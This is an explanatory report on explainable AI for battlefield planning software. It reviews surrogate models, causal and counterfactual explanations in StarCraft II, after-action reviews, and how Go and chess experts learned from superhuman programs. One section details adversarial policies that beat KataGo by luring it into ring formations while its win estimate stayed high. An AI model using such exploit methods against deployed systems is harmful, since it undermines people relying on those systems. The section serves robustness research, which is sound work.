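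Bastani and his coauthors give an extreme case. An agent walks left along a corridor and, at the right moment, steps down to collect a prize of 30 points. A copy that always walks left agrees with the agent at every step but one, misses the prize and earns nothing. Another copy always walks right, disagrees almost everywhere, and reaches a second prize worth 29.5 points. (The point values here are for a version with a time limit of 30 steps.)

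The researchers use this case to argue that a copy should aim for reward instead of raw agreement. That makes sense if the copy will replace the agent, but the copy that walks right would be useless as an explanation because it succeeds by acting differently from the agent. Likewise, the perfect scores of VIPER's trees show that the trees play well, but not that they play as the networks do, and the paper gives no agreement rates.

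Even a copy that recommends the same route as the network may do so for a different reason. If the enemy held the ridge mostly in the morning in the training battles, a decision tree that copies the network might use the time of day, while the network uses the enemy's presence on the ridge. They would recommend the same route until an enemy occupied the ridge at night. A developer who offers a copy as an explanation should therefore report its agreement rate separately for dangerous situations, and check that it still agrees with the network after changing the facts used in its rules.

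### The case against post-hoc explanation

Researchers have produced many of these methods without agreeing on how to judge them. Saulières counts 34 works on surrogate policies, half of which use decision trees, and finds no consensus even on how to classify explanation methods. Huber and coauthors note that most evaluations of explanations for agents had relied on user studies, which may measure only how convincing a saliency map looks.

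In February 2026, nearly fifty researchers from universities and companies argued in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the whole approach of using post-hoc explanations to earn users' trust is mistaken (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Their criticism does not cover models that are readable from the start, and they accept that post-hoc tools can help engineers find errors.

They argue in part that if a second, simpler model were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. So wherever people use such explanations, the second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They doubt that reform will help, and want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the system on its performance. They would continue research into the inner workings of networks,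 as long as nobody presents the results as explanations of the world.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. If a readable copy is faithful to the network, the method has succeeded, whether or not people still call the network a black box. An explanation can also be right about one question without matching the network everywhere. A decision tree might be wrong about river crossings but right that the planner would take the road if the ridge were empty. The staff can check that by removing the defenders from the ridge and running the planner again. Often a copy's faithfulness is unknown only because nobody has tested it, and the experiments with *Breakout* and *Amidar* show how to test it.

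Afroogh and colleagues also say that DARPA's program made readable models something of an afterthought. That fits poorly with research on reinforcement learning, where Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are understandable by design, against the 34 on surrogates. (Eight of the 54 come from research that did not aim at explanation.)

Their argument about trust is stronger. An untested explanation gives a commander no good reason to be more confident, and most of the claims in the survey by Atrey and her coauthors were untested. Checking the system's results is a sound alternative where results arrive regularly, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis. A planner for the bridge has no such record. Its developers can certify how often its plans win in a simulator, but any error in the simulator will also affect the certified win rate.

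## Do answers to "why not?" and "what if?" help people predict an agent?

A commander who hears "take the forest trail" is likely to ask "Why not the road?" or "What if the enemy leaves the ridge?" Both questions are contrastive because they compare the recommendation with another plan or another situation. Researchers have built several methods that answer such questions and tested them mostly on small strategy games. A good test of an answer is whether it helps people predict what the agent will do and when it will fail, since a commander needs to know this before consulting the software again. The answers improve these predictions somewhat, but not in every situation.

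Asking people whether they understand an agent can't replace testing whether they can predict what it will do. The display that Druce and colleagues built for the *Amidar* agent raised people's acceptance ratings but hardly improved their predictions of how the agent would do. Even that small improvement may have come from longer training, which lasted about 15 minutes for people with the display and less than five for those without it.

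### A causal map of the agent's actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers "why" and "why not" questions about an agent that plays a reduced version of *StarCraft II*. The agent has four actions, and nine quantities describe its situation, including how many supply depots, barracks and soldiers it has.

The researchers first draw a map by hand, with arrows showing which quantities influence which others. Each arrow is labeled with an action. For example, depots and barracks influence the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers. The last arrows lead to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which earn the agent reward. While the agent learns to play, the software records what happens after each action and uses these records to fit an equation for each influence. One such equation predicts the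 number of depots after the agent builds a depot.

The software answers "Why did you build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from that action to the reward. A full chain could be long, so the answer gives only the immediate effect, more depots, and the final goal, destroying more enemy units and buildings.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the software uses its equations to find the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then compares them with the present situation. In the researchers' example, the agent has one depot and would have needed three before barracks made sense. But the software prints only that building a depot is more desirable, because the agent's goal is to have more depots in order to destroy more of the enemy. It leaves out the three-depot threshold, which would have let the user predict when the agent would switch to barracks.

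The equations describe how the game works, not how the network computes its choice, so the answers are closer to justifications than to causes. The researchers therefore checked whether the map could predict the agent's next action. Its predictions were right 94.7 percent of the time in *StarCraft II*, between about 70 and 86 percent at best in four simpler tasks, and only 57 percent for a simulated walking robot. The answers are also limited to reasons that someone has drawn on the map, so they can't mention the ridge unless there is an arrow from it to the battalion's losses.

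The human study had 120 participants, recruited online and divided evenly into four groups. One group only watched the agent play. Another got simpler explanations, which named a quantity that an action was likely to increase. The other two got causal explanations, one in a shorter version and one in a more detailed version. After watching five clips and asking as many questions as they liked, participants saw eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

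The group with the shorter causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and the group without explanations averaged 8.53. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so watching the agent play without explanations had taught people very little. The causal explanations raised the average number of correct predictions from about 4.2 to about 5.5 out of eight. The group with the simpler explanations averaged 8.97 points, significantly less than the group with the shorter causal ones. The group with the detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, not significantly better than the group without explanations.

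People rated the shorter causal explanations as more complete, satisfying and sufficient in detail than the simpler ones, but they didn't feel they understood the agent significantly better, and they didn't trust it significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer contact, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, the result is good, because people learned to predict the agent without coming to trust it too much.

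Tim Miller, one of the researchers, also led related work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes a model for presenting an AI system's decisions to military commanders. In experiments, people who allocated resources with a planning agent's help did better, and trusted the agent more, when they got explanations. The university gives no figures and doesn't say whether any of these people were officers. The work led to a three-year project on maritime scenarios, in which intelligence analysts must judge whether a decision and the information behind it are trustworthy.

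### Splitting a value into parts

Reward decomposition, which keeps a separate value estimate for each part of the reward, answers "Why not the road?" with numbers from the agent itself. The value of an action is the sum of the parts:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Qₙ(s,a)

Here each numbered Q predicts the future reward of one type, such as ground gained or losses. With invented numbers, the two routes to the bridge might look like this:

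| Route | Ground gained | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| Trail | 7 | −2 | 5 |

The agent prefers the trail because it saves 3 points of losses and gives up only 2 points of ground. A planner can also see that the agent would switch to the road if the penalty for losses there fell below 4. The table doesn't show what would lower the penalty that far, such as the enemy leaving the ridge. The planner needs to know which parts of the situation the losses estimate depends on to work that out.

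*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this method alone and with saliency maps. In its small game, the agent's tank sits between four quadrants and has to attack something in one of them at each decision. The agent used a separate network to estimate each of six types of reward. Bars showed the six estimates for every possible attack, and saliency maps showed which objects each estimate depended on.

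The participants were 124 students who had never taken an AI course, and 97 of them had played strategy games for at least ten hours. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack. Then they saw what the agent did, along with the reward bars, the saliency maps, both or neither. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

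Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than students who saw neither, and only the combination had this effect. The explanations also helped people notice different things. Eight students, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its estimates while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the estimates continued to include those penalties. A staff could find similar faults in a planner, such as a prediction of heavy losses on an undefended road.

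The students' predictions were much less encouraging. Success rates varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and no group clearly improved over the session. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* that the reward bars helped with prediction more than the saliency maps did.

The agent did choose by adding up the numbers in the bars, so unfaithful explanations can't account for this result. A more likely reason is that the students had to predict each decision before they saw its bars. They knew that the agent added up six estimates, but they had to guess what those estimates would be in a new situation. A commander who knows that a planner weighs losses against ground is in the same position until the software has run.

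### Which "what if" should the software show?

CAMEL, the Charles River Analytics system, answers "what if" questions by looking for changes in the game that would have changed the agent's action. It describes these changes in quantities people can read, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. In one example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the agent would have moved to a different location if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. CAMEL's causal model, trained on several hundred recorded games, predicted the agent's actions in other recorded games with more than 99 percent accuracy.

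Even with an accurate model, someone must still choose which counterfactuals to show. Druce and colleagues found that there were almost always many different changes that would have altered the agent's decision. A large change in one quantity might be enough, or small changes in several, and one change could strengthen or cancel the effect of another. They illustrate the problem with a puzzle from philosophy about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure seems to explain their death. Druce and colleagues considered ranking the counterfactuals, but they regard an automatic ranking that reflects this kind of judgment as an unsolved problem.

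A military staff would also have trouble agreeing on a ranking. Suppose the planner would have chosen the road if the ridge were empty, if the battalion had twice as much artillery, or if there had been fog and the attack had started an hour earlier. The intelligence officer may want to hear about the ridge, because the enemy could leave it tonight. The artillery officer may prefer a condition the battalion can bring about. An engineer checking the software would look for a condition that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which someone entered the units.

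In another example, from Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, a user asks why the agent attacked and learns that it would have retreated if a certain enemy's health had been 50 percent higher. Even if true, this answer helps the user predict the agent only if enemies with that much health are likely to appear. To help users predict an agent, software should probably favor explanations based on conditions that will come up again.

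### Sharing a defense with an unreliable agent

In their final study, Druce and colleagues tested whether CAMEL's answers helped people work with an agent that sometimes failed. Players used two groups of five marines to defend a base in a small *StarCraft II* scenario. Enemies with different amounts of health appeared three at a time around the edges of the map. A player could control both groups or hand one of them to the agent. Each surviving marine was worth 20 points, and the supply depot's health was worth up to 100 more.

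The researchers planted rules that made the agent perform poorly in about a third of the waves by walking toward the enemy instead of attacking. One such rule applied when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Controlling everything alone was hard, so players had good reason to learn when they could trust the agent with half the force.

Players first defended the base alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent after studying CAMEL's explanations of recorded games. After the explanations, they understood more accurately how the agent worked and scored higher. They used it more in situations it handled well and less in those it handled badly. Some also worked around its faults. For example, the researchers often saw players position units to draw the enemies elsewhere once they knew about the rule for the bottom left.

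Practice may explain part of the improvement, although the researchers found no significant gains without the explanations. This account omits the number of players and the size of the gains. The result is still more relevant to a commander than a test of predicting the agent's next move, because the players had to predict when the agent would fail and act on that prediction. In the team's earlier test, which used images of pedestrians, explanations raised trust among 22 participants but did not make them better at predicting the system.

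But the planted faults were unusually easy to explain because they were short rules about position, health and numbers of units, the kinds of quantities CAMEL's model uses. The *Amidar* agent had memorized its moves, so there was no such rule to find.

### "No human would fail that way"

The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with *StarCraft II*, which gave them firm expectations, since commercial games use carefully built opponents that behave sensibly almost all the time. After a few bad failures, several players called the agent terrible and were reluctant to use it at all, even though it performed well in two-thirds of the waves.

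Other players understood an explanation but rejected it. They said it made no sense because they couldn't think of a reason for an agent to fail that way, and a human never would. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, so they knew the explanations were correct. An experienced officer could easily react the same way if told that a planner abandons its attack when it has an odd number of companies.

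Players also described the agent as if it were a person. One said it was scared of the big enemies. When the agent was only attacking the nearest enemy, players credited it with goals and tactics. Such descriptions can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who thinks the agent is scared will expect it to fight better once the big enemies are gone, but an agent following the planted rule will still fail against a small enemy in the bottom left.

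Druce and colleagues needed more than a display to correct these ideas. They warned players in advance about what the agent could do, led them through a tutorial, and had them read explanations aloud and say what they meant. They also showed sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play. The study tested the explanations together with this guided lesson, so the display alone may not produce the same results.

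### The Army's after-action review, adapted for software

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) at Oregon State University came to a similar conclusion. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, they adapted the US Army's after-action review for one person who has to decide when to rely on an AI agent. The Army devised the review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. The group goes over what the commander intended, what the opposing commander intended, what happened, why it happened and how to improve.

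A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective. The person then works through a series of the agent's decisions, and for each one:

1. says what should happen next;
2. watches the game and describes what happened;
3. suggests why it happened, then studies the agent's explanation;
4. says whether the agent should be allowed to make such decisions, and what it should do differently.

The Oregon State agent looks ahead in a *StarCraft II* game between two armies. It lists promising actions, predicts the enemy's replies and the resulting situations, and compares them. Its explanation is a diagram of part of this search, which shows the user what the agent expects to happen under each option. Users can answer "what if" questions about the agent's own actions directly from the diagram, which resembles the action, reaction and counteraction of a staff's war game.

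*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) compared this diagram with a version that showed only the value of each action. Both diagrams came from the same agent, so its choices were identical. According to Dodge and colleagues' summary of the whole series, the 11 people with the full diagram made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the 11 with the reduced version made 20. These counts show that people used the predictions when they had them, but not how many of the statements were right.

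The main experiment, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), tested the review procedure. In it, 65 people with experience of strategy games looked for faults in the agent's reasoning. Everyone saw the same explanations, which contained ten known faults. The researchers based these on mistakes the agent had made on its own, and exaggerated some that were too small to notice. In one, the agent predicted that a single building would produce two new units of a type in a round, when it can produce only one. In another, the agent estimated a better than 99 percent chance of winning with one action and a 0.1 percent chance with a nearly identical one.

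| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were known faults | 18% | 12% |

People who followed the procedure found almost three times as many of the faults. The paper's figure of "almost six times as likely" is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of success rates. The procedure required people to answer more questions about each decision and to finish one part of the diagram before starting the next, and either requirement may have made them search more thoroughly. Alan Fern, the project's leader, recalls in AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that DARPA was impressed enough to extend the team's funding for a year.

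Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports matched none of the ten. Some of those reports may have been reasonable objections to the agent's strategy, since the researchers had told participants to count anything they considered a problem. A staff that used the method would need more than one reviewer and time to sort through the reports. Returning to the Army's original group discussion might help, because officers could pool what they noticed.

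Researchers are still developing such tools. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool for reviewing short *Minecraft* missions carried out by people and an AI agent. The tool runs in a web browser, so researchers can test agents with people without a difficult installation. The cooking game Overcooked-AI, the best-known test of such teamwork, is simpler.

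### What an hour of training can cover

All these experiments used small games. Madumal's agent had four actions, and Anderson's chose among four quadrants. The participants were students, online workers or players, who trained and practiced for between about 40 minutes and a few hours. Druce and colleagues first tried a more complex *StarCraft II* scenario but had to abandon it, concluding that the hour available was too short to explain such an agent's many behaviors to a non-specialist.

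An hour-long briefing is therefore unlikely to teach a staff when a battlefield planner will fail. Officers have advantages that the participants lacked, since they know their subject and could work with the same software for months. They could practice what the experiments tested during exercises, with each officer writing down, before running the planner, which plan it will recommend and where it is likely to go wrong. The staff would then compare these predictions with the result and keep separate scores for familiar and new scenarios. Officers who can predict the planner only on ground they have practiced on have little reason to rely on it elsewhere. They would have to repeat some of this work whenever the developers retrain the network, because the new version may behave differently.

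Druce and colleagues also suggest that people may do better with a simpler, more consistent agent than with a more capable one whose failures are hard to predict, though they did not test the two against each other. If they are right, an army that compares planners only by how often each wins in simulation could buy the wrong one. Comparing the results that staffs achieve with each planner would be better.

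## How did chess and Go experts receive strong moves without explanations?

Chess and Go players have worked for years with programs that are far stronger than they are and give no reasons for their moves. Most players adopted the programs' ideas, usually after checking them at home. But researchers have found positions in which the strongest Go programs fail badly, and experts had not discovered these failures in years of using the programs.

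### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. In March 2016, a program called AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had trained AlphaGo on games between human experts and then by reinforcement learning in games against versions of itself.

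On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where almost no professional would have put one. According to Google Arts & Culture, one match commentator said, "I think we're seeing an original move," while double-checking the screens for a mistake. Lee took 15 minutes to reply. Bailey (2017) recalls in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that commentators called the move "beautiful" and "creative" once they got over the shock. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind.

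AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A terrible move could easily get the same estimate, because it measures only how likely people are to play a move. AlphaGo played move 37 because its search rated it above the more usual moves. A military planner could show a commander how rarely a staff would propose a plan and how highly the software rates it. The staff would then know which recommendations to check hardest, but they still wouldn't have an explanation for any of them.

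Ten years later, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Others disagree, and newer, stronger programs reportedly rate the move as very good but not the best available, with little effect on the chances of winning. AlphaGo's victory doesn't settle the matter, since a player can win despite a doubtful move.

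Experts watching live could not reliably tell an innovation from an error. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and early in the fifth it made a move that might have been either a mistake or a good new idea, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The program won that game and took the match 4–1. Its record was the main reason to give such moves the benefit of the doubt.

Garry Kasparov lost a chess match in 1997 to IBM's computer Deep Blue, whose play in the second game astonished him. He accused IBM of cheating and maintained the charge for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Kasparov couldn't try his own ideas against Deep Blue at home. Go players could later do this with programs like AlphaGo, and they reacted very differently.

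### What changed when players could run the programs

Go programs are far stronger than any human player. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win, and by the standard formula the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Serious players now widely use such programs to study the game.

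*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured what professional Go players learned. The study used KataGo, a free program of superhuman strength, to score 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of win rate it loses compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 56 percent of the time and the player's move 53 percent, the player's move scores 97.

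Quality had barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also left known paths earlier. In each game the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. The change in quality was larger for these novel moves than for all the others. The regression results work out as follows, in percentage points of win rate, with ordinary moves before AlphaGo set at zero:

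| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, professionals' novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than their other moves. Afterward, they were only about 0.09 points worse. The gains are small for a single move, but they can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

Players evidently learned something they could apply in new positions, rather than only memorizing the program's moves. The researchers tested this by looking at moves that players could not have memorized. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the moves that didn't match also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

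Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove novelty caused the improvement. The measure is also somewhat circular. Professionals study with KataGo and similar programs, so a KataGo-based score will count any error they learn from KataGo as progress.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarizes two studies that offer better evidence about the cause. One found that the quality of Go moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with much larger gains for younger players. In the other study, Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. Presumably the army players had also heard of move 37. If so, seeing a strong program's moves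 helped them much less than being able to query the program would have.

In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues analyzed 11.6 million moves by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from the neural-network programs of the late 2010s. (They claim marked gains in that period in their introduction, which conflicts with this result.) Yet Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that the influence of AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Perhaps chess professionals had less left to gain, because they had been training with very strong programs since the late 1990s. Earlier, in the 1980s, West German players with regular access to chess computers improved more than Soviet players without them.

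William "Blitz" Lee, the *Dota 2* professional whom Andrulis and colleagues quote on how players now copy the program OpenAI Five, also says, "When I see the bot make a play, it clicks in my head." The program had given him no reason for the play, but as an expert he could recognize one himself. One player's remark can't show how often this happens, or how often a play that "clicks" turns out to be good for a reason other than the one the player saw.

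### How players work out the reasons

Players don't immediately understand many strong moves. They investigate mostly by querying the program about particular positions and moves, as Schut and colleagues note. A player who doesn't understand a recommendation enters the move she would have made, has the program play the opponent's replies, and watches the win rate after each move. If it holds for four moves and drops sharply on the fifth, she looks for what the opponent gained at that point.

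*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, gives an example in which a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares farther, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The resulting positions are identical except that the black pawn is one square farther forward.

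The researchers showed the grandmaster AlphaZero's calculations, including the rejected move and Black's best answer to it. The grandmaster could then explain the difference. The direct move allows Black a promising advance on that side of the board. Once the pawn has moved, the advance is weaker and the pawn gives White something to attack. In another continuation, White can sacrifice the queen successfully if the pawn has moved, but loses if it is still on its starting square.

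This is close to Debrief's method with its simulated pilot, but the result is a justification that may not match what happened inside AlphaZero's network. A chess player can accept that because she wants to play well and can test the justification on the board before relying on it.

People find general principles later, after comparing many games. A book of AlphaZero's games and of experiments with the program appeared in January 2019, and players noticed patterns in its play, such as advancing the pawns near the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues warn that this approach interprets the program through ideas people already have, so it may miss ideas they have no name for.

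### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

To look for unnamed ideas, the researchers began with the lines of play that AlphaZero considered. For each position, they took the line it chose and some that it rejected, and recorded the activity of its network at every step. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. The dot means that the software multiplies each number in the activity by its weight and adds up the results. The researchers wanted a list made up mostly of zeros, so that it would pick out a single idea.

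A list of weights can satisfy this condition without representing anything useful, so most of the work went into discarding candidates. A concept counted as teachable only if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve at positions it had not seen. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates, and a novelty test eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to just one position, so these figures don't mean that 98 percent of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

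The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or other top players. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports the scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
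|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The tests were small. The totals imply 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so together they went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle on the second test. The second set may also have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The 2023 version said the results "show" an improvement, while the version published in 2025 more reasonably says they "suggest" one.

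One concept involved accepting a loss of material in exchange for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on the first test, but on the second considered the right pawn advance and rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero had evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the second test and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies even when they had learned the new concept.

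The familiar choice may sometimes be the sensible one. AlphaZero chooses moves as if both sides will play perfectly afterward, whereas people often prefer a slightly weaker line in which they are less likely to go wrong. A brilliant plan that depends on twenty precise follow-up moves is worth less to someone who won't find them all. A battalion would have the same problem if it started on a machine's plan and then lost contact with the machine.

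### A blind spot in KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that wins almost every game is safe to trust. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond. It could not see the network's weights, and it could make only legal moves.

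The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game with KataGo behind. That worked 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a much deeper fault. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. A user relying on that estimate would therefore have had little warning when it mattered most.

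The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

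KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault. Ordinary games rarely lead to such rings, so years of expert use did not reveal the fault.

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried their own defense, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds.

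| Version of KataGo | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |

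The defenses helped. Attackers won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, and the fourth attack in the table took about a quarter as much computing as the defense. But the third attack took less than 5 percent as much computing as the defense. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a quite different type, didn't remove the fault either.

To a person, the rings in these attacks differ only slightly, and all are easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, which a beginner can learn from one sentence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit them. A battle-planning program that trains against a simulated enemy of its own kind would run the same risk.

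None of this refutes move 37. A program can be right in nearly every position that players reach and still be hopeless in a few rare ones. A high win rate doesn't show how the program would do against an opponent who is looking for those positions.

### What players had that a commander lacks

None of the people who came to admire move 37 had to risk a game by playing it. Lee was the opponent, the commentators were spectators, and the professionals who later adopted AI moves had months to study them first. A commander who receives a strange plan at night is more like a player who is told move 37 mid-game and has to decide whether to play it. The closest evidence is the grandmasters' second test, in which they often considered AlphaZero's move but played something else.

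Chess and Go also have fixed rules, and everyone agrees who won at the end. The programs trained on exactly the game their users play, whereas a military planning program trains on a simulation of war. A commander can take a bridge and still dispute whether it was worth the losses. Chess and Go players see the whole board too, but that can't be essential to learning from a program, because players learned from OpenAI Five even though *Dota 2* hides much of the map.

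Commanders can get a limited form of this repetition. Their staffs can run a planner through thousands of simulated battles and study its habits, much as players studied AlphaZero's. But the staff learns how plans work in the simulator, which may differ from a real battle, whereas chess players study the actual game.

A player can check the program's move by entering her own and getting a reply in seconds. An army could build the same feature into a planning tool and let officers practice with it for months, as recommended in the Korean comparison. They would have far less time to use it during an operation.

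A player who tries a new idea and fails loses a game but learns from it. Commanders can experiment this way in exercises, where the stakes are nearly as low, but a failed experiment at the real bridge gets people killed.

Most chess and Go players face rivals who are trying to play well, but a commander's enemy also has every reason to search for situations in which the planner fails, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The enemy might not even need access to the planner. The automated attack on KataGo won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games against two other strong programs it had not been trained against, but people who had learned the ring trick beat both with it. An army that wants to rely on unexplained plans should therefore commission its own attack before it fields the software, and repeat it after every repair.

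## Do explanations make people rely on AI correctly, or only more?

Suppose planning software makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. An officer who sees only the recommendations might follow 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If the software also explains its recommendations, the officer might follow 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
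|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 80 | 96 |
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong advice refused (out of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer accepts eight more good plans and eight more bad ones, so reliance on the software rises but the number of correct decisions does not. Anyone who followed all 100 recommendations without reading them would also be correct 80 times. If a bad attack does more harm than a missed opportunity, the explanations made the overall result worse.

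With more accurate software, the same change in behavior would look like an improvement. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right and the officer followed the same shares of good and bad advice as before, correct decisions would rise from about 86 to 93. The officer would still follow nearly all the bad advice, and the total would rise only because just five recommendations were wrong.

### Tests with an AI no better than its users

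Many early studies of explanations can't show whether the explanations helped people judge the AI's advice or only persuaded them to follow it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulated recent experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. People could therefore have improved just by copying the AI more often, without judging its advice any better.

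To separate these possibilities, the researchers tested 1,626 people on tasks that an AI did about as accurately as they did. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. In each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. A researcher prepared the arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers. Participants earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90 percent of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

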